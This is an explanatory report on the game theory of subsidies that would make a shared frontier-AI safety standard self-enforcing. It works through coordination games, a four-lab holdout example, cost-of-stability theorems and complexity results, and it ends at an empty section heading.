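# Minimum subsidies to make a shared AI safety standard self-enforcing: what the cost-of-stability results imply

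## What problem would a subsidy for a shared safety standard solve?

A shared AI safety standard is a set of rules that competing developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) agree to follow, such as how to test a model before release or when to report an incident. Following the rules takes time and money, so a company that follows them while its rivals do not may fall behind. One possible remedy is a subsidy, in which an outside payer, such as a regulator or a company that rents out computing power, compensates some of the developers for following the standard. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can give an exact figure for the smallest payment that works, provided the payer first defines what the payment must achieve.

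Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI has publicly confirmed that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is much less clear what would hold a member to the rules. Nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers by late September, when Stan (2026) described the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. People inside the labs (in this report, companies that develop frontier AI models) also doubt that any lab can hold back alone. More than 1,200 employees signed a July petition on pacing AI development that cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum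 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The players here are labs. Each can adopt, which means keeping to the shared standard, or defect, which means leaving it for the lab's own practice. A payoff is a number for how much a lab values an outcome, and it can include profit, reputation, legal exposure and the lab's own worry about accidents. For questions about subsidies, payoffs must also be measured on the same scale as money, because the payer intends to make up a shortfall with cash. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it implies that a lab would give up being first to market for some sum.

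A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no lab can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Such an outcome can still be bad for everyone. Regret measures how far an outcome is from being an equilibrium. A lab's regret is the most it could gain by changing its choice alone, so an outcome is a Nash equilibrium when every lab's regret is zero.

Consider two labs with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to lab 1 and the second to lab 2.

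| Coordination game | Lab 2 adopts | Lab 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 adopts | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Lab 1 defects | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

A lab that defects gets 6 whatever the other lab does. A lab that adopts gets 10 if the other also adopts and 0 if it defects. Each lab therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Both adopting and both defecting are Nash equilibria, but each lab gets 4 less when both defect.

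Suppose instead that a lab that defects while its rival adopts can take the rival's customers, which raises its payoff from 6 to 18 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab 2 adopts | Lab 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 adopts | 10, 10 | 0, 18 |
| Lab 1 defects | 18, 0 | 6, 6 |

A lab now gets a higher payoff from defecting whatever the other lab does. It gets 18 rather than 10 if the other lab adopts the standard, and 6 rather than 0 if the other lab defects. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each lab 6 instead of the 10 it would get if both adopted.

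Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It may be, but the employees' statement about competitive pressure doesn't establish that. A lab that adopts alone gets 0 in both tables and would rather have 6, so employees of labs in either game could sincerely have signed it. To tell the games apart, we need to know whether a lab would want to keep to the standard once it was sure its rivals were doing so, as it would in the coordination game.

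A subsidy works differently in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, paying each adopter slightly more than 8 is enough, because adopting then beats defecting whatever the other lab does. In the coordination game, two labs that both adopt will continue without payment, but if both defect, a small payment will not get them to switch. Heijmans (2023) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of market failure in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*. In the first kind, people ignore their effect on others, as when a household emits too much, and a tax or subsidy that reflects that effect can correct their choice. The second kind is a coordination problem, which has several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Heijmans argues that a simple corrective tax or subsidy cannot solve it.

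This argument depends on strategic complementarity, which means that each lab's incentive to adopt the standard grows as more of the others adopt it. In the coordination table, that incentive rises from −6 when the other lab defects to +4 when the other lab adopts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it falls from −6 to −8.

Anshelevich and Sekar (2018), in *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, use "coordination game" for any game where a player's payoff rises as more players choose what that player chose. The term once meant only games in which players benefit only if they all pick the same thing. In the broader sense, players may still have strong individual preferences. In the paper's example, which is close to the case here, a company may drop a common standard if its proprietary technology is worth far more to it than coordinating is.

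They also give an example of how coordination fails. Several firms must each choose a location. A firm gets one unit for picking its favourite place and one more for every other firm that picks the same place. The firms would do best if they all chose the same place. But suppose each has settled in its own favourite. A firm that moves to join another gains one unit for sharing a place and loses one for leaving its favourite, so it has no reason to move. The firms stay scattered because each responds to where the others already are, not because any of them is greedy or careless.

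Something similar could happen to safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published safety policies, found that several measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken together over time. To the extent that a lab's caution depends on its rivals' caution, its incentives are complementary, so a group of such labs can become less cautious together as well as more cautious.

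### Four labs and one holdout

An example with two labs is too small to show who should get the subsidy, so this one uses four, called A, B, C and D. The amounts are in abstract units chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company.

A lab that adopts the standard gains 10 for each other lab that also adopts it. This gain could come from shared test suites, auditors who accept one set of paperwork, or a certificate that customers learn to trust because most of the industry carries it. The 10 includes only benefits that adopters alone receive. It excludes a lower chance of an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, because defectors would benefit from that too.

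A lab that keeps its own practice gets a fixed payoff whatever the others do: 16 for A, 20 for B, 24 for C and 36 for D. This payoff is the lab's adoption cost, because the lab gives it up by adopting the standard. Heijmans uses the same form of payoffs, with a fixed payoff for staying out and a payoff for joining that rises with the number of others who join.

| Lab | Adoption cost | Payoff if all four adopt | Gain from staying in | Regret |
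|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 24 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 36 | 30 | −6 | 6 |

If all four labs adopt the standard, each has three fellow adopters and gets 30. A, B and C prefer to stay, but D prefers to leave because it would get 36 on its own, 6 more than if it stayed.

If D leaves, A, B and C each have two fellow adopters and get 20 from the standard. C would get 24 outside it, so C leaves too. A and B then get 10 each, less than the 16 and 20 they would get outside, so they also leave. D's modest preference for its own practice therefore ends a standard that the other three labs were content with.

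The outcome where no lab adopts, on the other hand, is stable. A lab that adopted alone would get 0, and even A, the lab with the least to lose, would give up 16. Without a subsidy, no adoption is the only Nash equilibrium of the four-lab example. In a group of three adopters each member gets 20, but any such group includes C or D, and both give up more than 20 by adopting. In a group of two each member gets 10, which is less than any lab gives up by adopting.

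The four labs' payoffs total 120 when all of them adopt the standard and 96 when none do, so the labs as a group lose 24 when the standard collapses. D, however, gains 6, because it gets 30 when all adopt and 36 when none do, so appeals to the common good are unlikely to persuade it. The payoffs also leave out the public, whose safety is presumably the reason a government would pay for a standard.

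### The smallest payment that keeps everyone in

The payer would have to spend at least 6 to make full adoption a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it promises each lab a payment on condition that the lab adopts the standard. If the other three labs stay in, a lab will also stay if 30 plus its payment is at least what it could get outside. A, B and C meet this condition without a payment, but D needs at least 6. Each lab's condition depends only on its own payment, so the minimum total is the sum of the four minimum payments, 0 + 0 + 0 + 6.

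*Compensate to Not Deviate* (Bilò, Monaco and Moscardelli, 2026) states the same reasoning for games in general, with any number of players and choices. A player's regret in an outcome is the most it could gain by changing only its own choice. The subsidy needed to stabilise the outcome is the sum of the players' regrets. The paper calls an outcome a subsidized equilibrium if that sum fits within a given budget, expressed as a share of the highest total payoff the players could reach together. In the four-lab example the highest total is 120, so full adoption needs a budget of 5%.

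A's margin of 14 does not reduce the subsidy, because regrets cannot fall below zero and a payer that only hands out money cannot take A's surplus and give it to D. If D receives exactly 6, it is indifferent between staying and leaving. This is enough for a Nash equilibrium, though a cautious payer would add a little.

The subsidy works only if D receives it on the condition that it keeps to the standard. If the payer gave D 6 regardless of what D did, D would compare 36 inside with 42 outside and still leave. So the payer has to be able to tell whether D is keeping to the standard, and to stop paying if it is not. The payer also has to know that D's adoption cost is 36, which D has an incentive to overstate. Both requirements are difficult to meet because a lab's internal practice is hard to see from outside.

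Giving all four labs the same grant would cost four times the minimum subsidy and produce the same equilibrium. Each grant has to be 6, the amount needed to keep the holdout, so the total is 24, and 18 of that goes to labs that would have stayed anyway. The total also equals the labs' entire joint gain from the standard. A payer might still prefer equal grants, because paying only the holdout looks like a reward for being difficult, and a public body may have trouble defending that to the other three labs.

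The subsidy is small in this example because complementarity is strong. If each fellow adopter were worth 12, full adoption would give every lab 36 and D would stay without a subsidy. At 8, the payoff from full adoption drops to 24, so C is just willing to stay and D's regret is 12, twice what it is in the example. At 7, the payoff is 21, C needs 3 and D needs 15, for a total of 18. At 5, all four labs have regrets, which total 36. The payer therefore needs to know how much the most reluctant lab gives up and how much adopters gain from one another. Small errors in estimating the gain are expensive because they change every lab's payoff at once.

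### Four meanings of "self-enforcing"

This answers the question for one meaning of "self-enforcing". People may mean at least four different things by the term, and each has its own minimum subsidy.

The weakest is that no single lab leaves while the others stay. This is the Nash equilibrium, at a price of 6.

A payer might also want to prevent groups of labs from leaving together. An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group can leave with every member better off. In the four-lab example, achieving this requires no extra subsidy, but only because the example assumes that a lab outside the standard gets the same amount whether it leaves alone or with others. Suppose instead that C and D could write a laxer standard of their own and each gain 10 from the other's compliance. Leaving together would give C 34 and D 46, while staying gives them 30 and 36, including D's subsidy, so both would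 leave even though C would not leave alone.

The subsidy of 6 makes full adoption an equilibrium, but it leaves another in which no lab adopts. If nobody is adopting, D would collect 6 by adopting alone but give up 36. To make full adoption the only equilibrium, which economists call unique implementation, a payer using flat payments for adopting must spend at least 16, because at least one lab has to be willing to adopt alone and A needs the smallest payment to do so. The payer might save the difference by announcing the full-adoption equilibrium and trusting every lab to expect it, but Heijmans describes the ability to steer players in this way as "a power economists have been reluctant to grant". The 6 may be enough for labs that already keep to a common standard, but probably not for labs that have yet to start.

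The most demanding reading is that adopting is each lab's best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. A flat payment then has to be enough even for a lab that adopts alone and gains nothing from the others. Each lab must therefore receive its full adoption cost, for a total of 16 + 20 + 24 + 36 = 96, sixteen times the first figure.

Writers often call any of these amounts the "cost of stability", though strictly the term applies to none of them. It comes from coalitional games, which describe what each group of players can earn together and how the members might divide it. There, the cost of stability is the smallest outside payment that leaves some division no subgroup can improve on by acting alone. Anshelevich and Sekar, who study payments to individual players much like the ones above, call it a similar idea in a setting where players can transfer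 payoffs among themselves. Confusing the two can change the answer completely. In the four-lab example, the strict cost of stability is zero, because A, B and C gain 30 between them from full adoption and could pay D its 6 without outside help.

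## What has been proved about the payments that hold a coordinated outcome together?

The payment of 6 that holds all four labs to the standard comes from one set of numbers. Anshelevich and Sekar proved an upper limit on the payment for a whole family of coordination games and concluded that "a little incentivizing goes a long way", though this holds in fewer cases than it seems to. A simpler limit halfway through their proof is more useful to a payer than the rest of the work.

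### What each player gets

The games have any number of players, and each picks one strategy from the same list. For labs, a strategy is a set of safety rules, which could be an outside standard or one lab's own practice. A player's payoff has two parts: a stand-alone payoff, which it gets from a strategy even if nobody else picks it, and a gain from each other player who picks the same one. In symbols, player i's payoff in an outcome s is

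uᵢ(s) = wᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ γᵢⱼ w(i, j)

Here sᵢ is i's strategy, wᵢ(sᵢ) is its stand-alone payoff, and the sum runs over every other player j who chooses the same strategy. The number w(i, j) is the total gain that i and j create by choosing alike, and γᵢⱼ is i's share of it. Each pair's two shares add up to 1.

The shares need not be equal. A small lab might gain much more than the market leader when both use the same tests. Anshelevich and Sekar measure this inequality with an imbalance parameter, γ, the largest ratio between two partners' shares in any pair. In the four-lab example, every pair creates 20 and each partner takes 10, so γ is 1. If one partner in some pair took everything, γ would be infinite.

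The formula rests on two assumptions that matter for safety standards. Gains add up pair by pair, so a third adopter brings a lab the same benefit as a second. A pair also gains the same amount whatever strategy it shares, so two labs gain as much from sharing a lax rule as from sharing a strict one.

### Three players who never settle

With only two strategies, such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, and a simple procedure finds one. First, players on strategy 1 who prefer strategy 2 move there one at a time, until no one else wants to move. Then players on strategy 2 who prefer strategy 1 move back in the same way. Each return makes strategy 1 more attractive to the players already there, so none of them wants to leave. The resulting equilibrium has at least half the highest possible total payoff.

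A game with three strategies may have no equilibrium. Anshelevich and Sekar show this with a three-player example, using the stand-alone payoffs below (1.41 stands for the square root of 2).

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Gains 1 from the company of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | Player 2 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | Player 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | Player 1 |

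Each player has a favourite strategy, called its home here. No player wants the strategy it values at 0, because that gives only 1 even with company. Player 1 can stay home for 1.41 or go to player 2's home, where it gets 2 if player 2 is there and 1 if not. It therefore wants to leave home exactly when player 2 stays home. Player 2 has the same relationship to player 3, and player 3 to player 1. Each player wants to do the opposite of the next one round the ring, which is impossible with three players, so at least one of them always wants to move.

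A small payment can end the chase. Suppose the payer wants all three players to choose strategy 1. Player 1 then gets 2.41 and player 3 gets 2, and neither could do better by switching. Player 2 gets only 1, from matching player 3, and could get 1.41 by switching. A payment of 0.41 to player 2 is therefore enough to keep all three on strategy 1. Their total payoff there is 5.41, the most they can reach, and the payment is just under 8% of it.

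In this example one partner takes the whole gain in every pair. But if each player has a fixed weight, and every pair splits its gain in proportion to the two weights, players who keep switching to something better always reach an equilibrium, even when the shares are unequal. The four labs split their gains equally, which is a special case of this rule, so they can't keep switching forever as the players in this example can. *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (2015), which studies a related class of games on undirected networks, likewise found that an equilibrium always exists, but that there is no limit to how far the worst one can fall below the optimum.

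Anshelevich and Sekar give an example in which even the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum by a factor close to the number of strategies. The following version has four players and numbers chosen for convenience. A central player gets 100 from strategy 1, plus 100 for each other player who chooses the same strategy as it does, whichever that is. Each of the other three gets 2 from a favourite strategy of its own and 1 from choosing the same strategy as the central player. In equilibrium, the three keep to their favourites and the group earns at most 107. If everyone moved to strategy 1, the group would earn 403, and keeping the three there would take a payment of 1 to each. This example is the strongest support for the claim that small payments can produce large gains, since a total payment of 3 nearly quadruples the group's earnings.

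### Outcomes that are nearly stable

When a game has no equilibrium, or only poor ones, one alternative is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can multiply its payoff by more than α by switching strategies. Anshelevich and Sekar find one with a procedure they call one-shot best response. Everyone starts on the same strategy. Any player who could multiply its payoff by at least α by leaving may switch once, to whatever strategy is best at that moment. The procedure ends when nobody still on the starting strategy could gain that much.

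Players who never moved cannot gain more than a factor of α by moving, or the procedure would have continued. A player who did move might now prefer a strategy it rejected, because more players may have joined that strategy since. Those players must have come from the starting strategy, so the rejected strategy now offers the mover at most the sum of what it and the starting strategy offered when the mover chose. At that time, the rejected strategy was no better than the chosen one, and the starting strategy was worth at most 1/α as much as the chosen one. The mover can therefore multiply its payoff by at most 1 + 1/α by switching.

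The outcome is stable to within a factor of α or 1 + 1/α, whichever is larger. The smallest factor the procedure can guarantee is the golden ratio, about 1.618, which it reaches when α is also 1.618. Setting α to 2 gives less stability but a higher total payoff. If pairs split their gains equally, the outcome is worth at least 35% of the optimum when α is 1.618 and at least 50% when α is 2, however many strategies there are.

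Calling this "nearly stable" is generous, because at a factor of 1.618 a player may be passing up a gain of 62%. It might do so if switching were expensive, and a lab that had built its testing around one standard would face some cost in changing. A payer could also make up the difference, but this would cost 62% of the group's total payoff if every player could gain that much by switching. In the four-lab example, full adoption without a subsidy is an approximate equilibrium with a factor of only 1.2, because D could get 36 instead of 30.

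### The payment theorem, step by step

In their main theorem, Anshelevich and Sekar prove that payments of at most ρW/(α − 1) are enough to make the optimum itself a Nash equilibrium, for any α between 1.618 and 2. Here W is the optimum's total payoff, and ρ is the share of W that the approximate equilibrium achieves. If the approximate equilibrium is bad, ρ is small and small payments are enough to stabilize the optimum, while if ρ is large, the group already has a good outcome that is nearly stable.

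The proof starts from the players who would leave the optimum if nobody paid them. Each needs a payment equal to its regret. Counting only the stand-alone part of its present payoff, and ignoring its present gains from company, can only overstate that payment. Adding up over all the leavers gives

total payment ≤ a + g − a₀

where a is the leavers' stand-alone payoffs in the places they would go to, g is the company gains they would find there, and a₀ is the stand-alone payoffs they have now.

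The next step is to find an upper bound on g. If every player used the same strategy, the total payoff would be at least T, the sum of the gains of all pairs. The optimum's total payoff must therefore also be at least T. If A is the stand-alone part of that payoff and G is the part that comes from pairs choosing alike, then A + G ≥ T. The gains in g come only from pairs that choose differently in the optimum, so they do not overlap with G, and g + G ≤ T. Together, these inequalities give g ≤ A.

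Replacing g with A gives

total payment ≤ a + (A − a₀)

The bracket contains the stand-alone payoffs of the players who would stay anyway. The right-hand side therefore counts each player's stand-alone payoff once, using the strategy a leaver would switch to or the strategy a stayer already has. No player's stand-alone payoff can be higher than the one from its favourite strategy, so the total payment is at most F, the sum of all players' stand-alone payoffs from their favourite strategies.

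The last step relates F to the approximate equilibrium. Anshelevich and Sekar run the one-shot procedure at two thresholds, α and 1/(α − 1), and keep the better result. In the run at 1/(α − 1), a player who moved ended up with at least its favourite stand-alone payoff, because it could have chosen that strategy and no player sharing its new strategy left afterwards. A player who stayed has at least α − 1 times its favourite stand-alone payoff, or it would have moved. The total payoff from this run is therefore at least (α − 1)F. The result they keep is at least as good, so ρW ≥ (α − 1)F, or F ≤ ρW/(α − 1). Since the payments are at most F, the theorem follows.

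### How much is a little?

Anshelevich and Sekar illustrate the theorem with an approximate equilibrium worth a tenth of the optimum. At α = 1.618, the limit is then 0.1/0.618, or 16% of the optimum's total payoff. If the approximate equilibrium is worth half the optimum, the limit rises to 81%. If it is worth more than about 62% of the optimum, the limit exceeds the optimum's total payoff and is no longer useful.

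The 16% case is also unusual. The paper's guarantees for the one-shot procedure set a lower bound on ρ, and therefore on the limit the theorem can give. When there are many strategies, these lower bounds are as follows.

| Largest imbalance in any pair (γ) | Lowest ρ at α = 1.618 | Lowest limit on payment | Lowest ρ at α = 2 | Lowest limit on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 0.35 | 57% | 0.50 | 50% |
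| 2 | 0.29 | 47% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 19% | 0.15 | 15% |

If labs share the gains from a common standard equally, the upper bound that this form of the theorem places on the payment is always at least half of what they earn together. At α = 1.618, ρ can be as low as 0.1 only if one partner in some pair gets more than twelve times as much of the pair's gain as the other.

The actual payments may be smaller than this. When the company of other labs matters much more than the choice of strategy, F is small compared with W, and so are the payments. But ρ may still be close to 1, in which case the theorem's final formula doesn't show how small they are. The limit F is better to work with. A payer can calculate it from what each lab would earn on its own under the rules it likes best, without running the procedure or knowing how labs share their gains.

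F is still only an upper bound. For the four labs it is 96, which is also the cost of making adoption a dominant strategy, but the payment actually needed to keep everyone on the outside standard is 6.

In other games the payment comes close to F. One example has a leader and three followers. The leader values its own practice at 10 and gains another 10 from each follower who joins it. Each follower values its own practice at 9 and gains nothing from joining the leader. The total payoff is highest, at 40, when everyone uses the leader's practice. Each follower then needs 9 to stay, so the payments come to 27, about two-thirds of the total payoff, compared with an F of 37.

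If each follower and the leader instead split their 10 equally, the total is still 40, but each follower gets 5 from coordinating with the leader and needs only 4 more. The payments fall from 27 to 12. A payer that can influence how labs share the gains may therefore save more that way than by looking for a better set of payments, for example by insisting that the leader open its test suites to the rest. Anshelevich and Sekar likewise recommend nearly equal sharing, along with higher switching costs, to designers of such systems.

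### Gains that more than add up

Everything so far assumes that each participant's gain is the sum of its separate gains from each partner. Such games already have strategic complementarity, but Anshelevich and Sekar use "complementarity" for a stronger property, in which joining a group is worth more than the sum of what joining each of its parts separately would be worth. A safety certificate could have this property if customers ignored it when two labs carried it but demanded it once four did.

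They did not prove the payment theorem for such games. What they have is a weaker result for games with a limit on the effect. Suppose that joining two groups together never makes their company worth more than r times the sum of its value in each. The one-shot procedure then finds an approximate equilibrium with a factor of

(r + √(r(r + 4)))/2

This factor is 1.618 at r = 1, 2.73 at r = 2 and 5.85 at r = 5. At r = 5, a player might therefore be able to multiply its payoff nearly sixfold by leaving, and few people would call that stable. The certificate that is worthless with two adopters and valuable with four has no finite r.

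Without a limit, even a very loose approximate equilibrium may not exist. For any number c, Anshelevich and Sekar construct a game with three players and three strategies in which some player can always switch strategies and multiply its payoff by c. The game is a harsher version of the ring above. With c = 10, a player gets 1,000 in its best situations, 100 alone at home, and 10 when all three players choose its least favourite strategy.

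A payer can still stabilize this game with a small subsidy. Suppose all three players choose strategy 1. Two of them get 1,000 each and want to stay. The third gets 10 but could get 100 by switching, so it needs a payment of 90 to stay, which is 4.5% of the group's total payoff of 2,010. The subsidy is small because it depends on the sum of the players' regrets in money, whereas an approximate equilibrium depends on the largest gain a player could make by switching, relative to its own payoff. A player with a very small payoff could multiply it by ten by switching and still need little compensation to stay.

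Full adoption of one standard is easier to analyse than the general case. If every lab is on the same standard, a lab that leaves alone has nobody to join, so it gets only its stand-alone payoff. As long as no lab's payoff from adopting is negative, its regret is at most that stand-alone payoff, whatever the shape of the gains. The total payment is then at most F. This bound follows from the definitions and holds even if the standard isn't the optimum. If the outside standard gave each of the four labs 30 when all adopted it and nothing otherwise, keeping them on the shared standard would still cost 6. The long proof is needed for optima that leave players in several separate camps, where a player who leaves one camp could join another.

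### Whose practice becomes the standard?

So far, each of the four labs has had two choices: the outside standard or its own practice. But one lab's practice could also become the common standard. Suppose any lab can adopt any other lab's practice. A lab gets its usual stand-alone payoff only when it uses its own practice, but it still gains 10 for each other lab that uses the same rules. If all four use the same rules, the payoffs are as follows:

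| All four labs use | A | B | C | D | Total | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outside standard | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 6 |
| A's practice | 46 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 136 | 6 |
| B's practice | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 140 | 6 |
| C's practice | 30 | 30 | 54 | 30 | 144 | 6 |
| D's practice | 30 | 30 | 30 | 66 | 156 | 0 |

The optimum is for everyone to use D's practice, and it needs no subsidy. D was the only lab that wanted to leave, and now it has no better option. The other three get 30 each, the same as under the outside standard and more than the 16, 20 and 24 they would get alone. The one-shot procedure starts everyone on D's practice, because that practice has the largest total stand-alone payoff, and nobody moves. So ρ is 1, and the theorem's final formula gives a limit of at least 100% of the total, although the payment actually needed is zero.

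This result should worry a payer who cares about safety. The whole 36-unit advantage of D's practice goes to D, which may value the practice so highly because it is well designed, or because it is cheap and leaves out the slowest tests. The model does not distinguish between these cases. Its "optimum" is the outcome with the highest total value to the labs, and the people an accident would hurt are not players. An efficient way to stabilise the optimum could therefore end up stabilising the laxest rules on offer.

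A payer can put a price on the difference. If it cares only about its own budget and the public, it should pay to hold the outside standard whenever that standard is worth more than 6 extra to the public. If it also counts the labs' payoffs, the bar is 36, because that is what the labs lose in total. (The subsidy itself is then only a transfer from payer to lab.)

The ranking also assumes that A, B and C don't mind using a rival's rules. They might mind a lot if D could rewrite those rules to suit its next model. If each of the three valued a neutral standard at 12 more than D's practice, both outcomes would be worth 156 to the labs as a group, though D would still need its payment of 6.

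The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face this choice if it built its rules on one member's existing policy. Starting from the policy of the member least willing to change would be natural, since this makes agreement cheapest. In the example, that is how D gets the outcome it wants without being paid.

### Subsidised equilibria

A payer that prefers the outside standard needs a theory that covers outcomes other than the optimum. In the subsidised equilibria of Bilò and colleagues, which apply well beyond coordination games, any outcome can be the target as long as the budget covers the players' regrets. Every outcome qualifies if the budget is large enough, so the interesting question is how small the budget can be before some games have no subsidised equilibrium.

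Bilò and colleagues prefer this idea to approximate equilibrium because it doesn't require anyone to accept a loss. They also point out that a fixed tolerance treats players unequally. If one player's costs are always above 1,000 and another's are never above 10, a tolerance of 10 is trivial for the first player but covers the second player's entire cost.

To compare outcomes, they subtract the subsidy from the total payoff. In the four-lab example, this leaves 114 for the outside standard and 156 for D's practice. Like the theorem, their measure counts only payoffs to players. But the payer can choose a target on other grounds and then find the subsidy it requires.

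Bilò and colleagues' main result on computation covers exact potential games. In these games, each outcome can be assigned a number that changes by exactly a player's gain or loss whenever that player switches. Such games always have a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can take impractically long. Under mild conditions, a payer with any budget above zero can avoid this difficulty. The method starts near the optimum and lets players switch only when they gain more than a small amount ε. Every switch raises the number by more than ε, and the number has a maximum, so the switching must stop. At that point no player can gain more than ε by switching, so a total subsidy of nε is enough to keep all n players in place. A smaller budget takes longer, but the time grows only in proportion to a power of one over the budget.

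The method works for several well-known classes of games, including those where players form groups and each pair gets the same benefit from being together, those where drivers choose routes and slow one another down, and those where users split the cost of shared facilities. Anshelevich and Sekar show that coordination games with equal sharing also have the required number, so the method should work for the four labs too. The payer doesn't choose where the switching stops, so the procedure may find an outcome that is cheap to hold but isn't the one the payer wants.

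Bilò and colleagues also studied games with no equilibrium, where their limits are less encouraging. In directed cut games, each player picks one of two sides and gains from being on the opposite side from certain others. Some of these games have no subsidised equilibrium unless the budget is at least half of the best total payoff. One example has three players in a ring, each gaining 1 by differing from the next. As with the three players who never settled, no outcome is stable without a subsidy. At most two players can differ from the next at once, and the third gets 0 and would gain 1 by switching. The smallest subsidy that works is therefore 1, half the best total payoff of 2.

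In directed cut games, a budget equal to the optimum's total payoff is always enough. If every gain has the same size, three-fifths of that payoff is enough, and one-half is enough if each player also has at least two others it wants to differ from. The proof of the one-half result considers what happens on average when every player chooses a side by tossing a coin. A player who wants to differ from d others then has an average regret of at most d/4, while the optimum is worth at least d/2 per player, so some outcome needs a subsidy of no more than half the optimum's total payoff.

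These fractions do not apply to labs that gain from following the same rules. They would be relevant if a lab gained by differing from a rival, for instance by marketing its models as refusing fewer requests. A payer might then have to spend a large part of what the labs earn, and even the cheapest stable outcome might not be a common standard.

### Subsidies for shared costs

A payer can also subsidise the things that players use, such as a common testing facility, instead of paying the players. Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues (2011) studied this for networks in *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies*. Each user needs a route to the same central point, and the users of a link split its cost equally. The cheapest network that connects everyone may not be an equilibrium, because a distant user may prefer to build a shortcut.

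Suppose four users sit in a line running out from the centre, and the four links connecting them to it cost 1 each. The user at the far end needs all four links. It splits the cost of the link nearest the centre with three others, the next with two and the next with one, and it pays for the last alone. It therefore pays 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.08, and would leave if it could build a direct link to the centre for 1.

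The payer's cheapest solution is to cover all of the last link and a sixth of the one before it. This costs 1.17, or 29% of the network's total cost, and brings the user's bill down to exactly 1. As more users are added to the line, the share rises towards 1/e, or about 37%. Augustine and colleagues proved that 37% is always enough to hold a cheapest network of this kind together, and that some networks need almost that much. Bilò and colleagues later showed that 37% is also enough if the money goes directly to the users. They suggest that a government could use such payments to have private companies build infrastructure that the government cannot afford alone.

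The way the payer spends the money in this example also applies to AI safety standards, though the 37% figure does not, because such standards are not networks of this kind. A unit spent on the last link cuts the reluctant user's bill by a full unit, while a unit spent on the first link cuts it by only a quarter of a unit, and the rest goes to users who would have stayed anyway. Likewise, a payer trying to keep D on a shared standard should cover costs that D bears alone, such as refitting its release process, before contributing to a test suite that all four labs use.

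The subsidy can also be smaller if the payer is allowed to cover part of a link's cost. If the payer had to cover each link completely or not at all, the example would need a subsidy of 2 instead of 1.17. Augustine and colleagues found that some networks need 61% under this restriction.

### How hard is it to find the smallest subsidy?

Once a payer has chosen a target, finding the cheapest payments is usually easy. In the games of Anshelevich and Sekar, the payer only has to compare each player's present payoff with what that player could get from each alternative. Four labs choosing among five sets of rules would require sixteen comparisons. Subsidies on shared links are more complicated because each one changes several players' costs. Even so, Augustine and colleagues showed that linear programming, a standard method, finds the minimum efficiently.

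Choosing the target outcome is harder, because finding the optimum in a coordination game with more than two strategies is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case and most computer scientists believe none exists. Anshelevich and Sekar show that a payer can efficiently find an outcome worth at least 85% of the optimum and hold it in place within the same payment limit. In the network games, choosing the best design for a given budget is NP-hard even when the budget is zero.

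Finding payments that rule out every bad equilibrium is also hard. *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes* (Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma, 2024) studies systems whose parts belong to different owners, such as a road network run by several authorities. Each owner decides whether to repair its part, and all of them suffer if the system fails. The paper proves that finding the smallest total subsidy that makes the system work in every equilibrium is NP-hard. The difficulty is deciding whom to pay. In the paper's construction, the system works only if at least one owner in each of many overlapping pairs makes a repair, so minimizing the subsidy means finding the smallest group of owners that includes someone from every pair.

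NP-hardness should not be an obstacle for a payer dealing with four labs. It describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and a computer could instantly check all 625 ways for four labs to choose among five sets of rules. Balcan and colleagues also show that a payer with many similar cases can learn a good subsidy from a reasonable number of past games instead of solving each new one exactly.

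Having few players helps less if each has many choices that the payer cannot see. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) consider a payer that wants a joint project to succeed. Each agent secretly picks a set of costly actions, and the payer sees only whether the project succeeds. When the actions reinforce one another, no efficient method can guarantee the payer any fixed fraction of the best result it could get, even with two agents, unless P = NP (that is, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently).

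The payer's goal there is its own profit, so the problem differs somewhat from finding a minimum subsidy. But a safety standard could easily have the same structure, with dozens of measures that work better together. Forty optional measures allow about a trillion combinations. Ezra and colleagues found that it is still easy to predict the best equilibrium under a given contract, by starting with every agent taking every action and letting each in turn drop the actions it is better off without. Searching among contracts is hard, because there can be an enormous number of payment schemes worth considering even with two agents. A payer that could see which measures a lab has taken could avoid that search by paying for the measures directly.

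## What if several labs leave together, or pay one another to stay?

The payments described so far are based on the assumption that each lab decides alone and keeps what it earns. But real labs can negotiate, so two that dislike a standard might leave it together, and three that like it might pay a fourth to stay. The strict cost of stability comes from coalitional game theory, which covers both possibilities. The theory gives a cost of zero for the four labs, but that result depends on what a lab expects the others to do if it leaves.

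### What a group can earn

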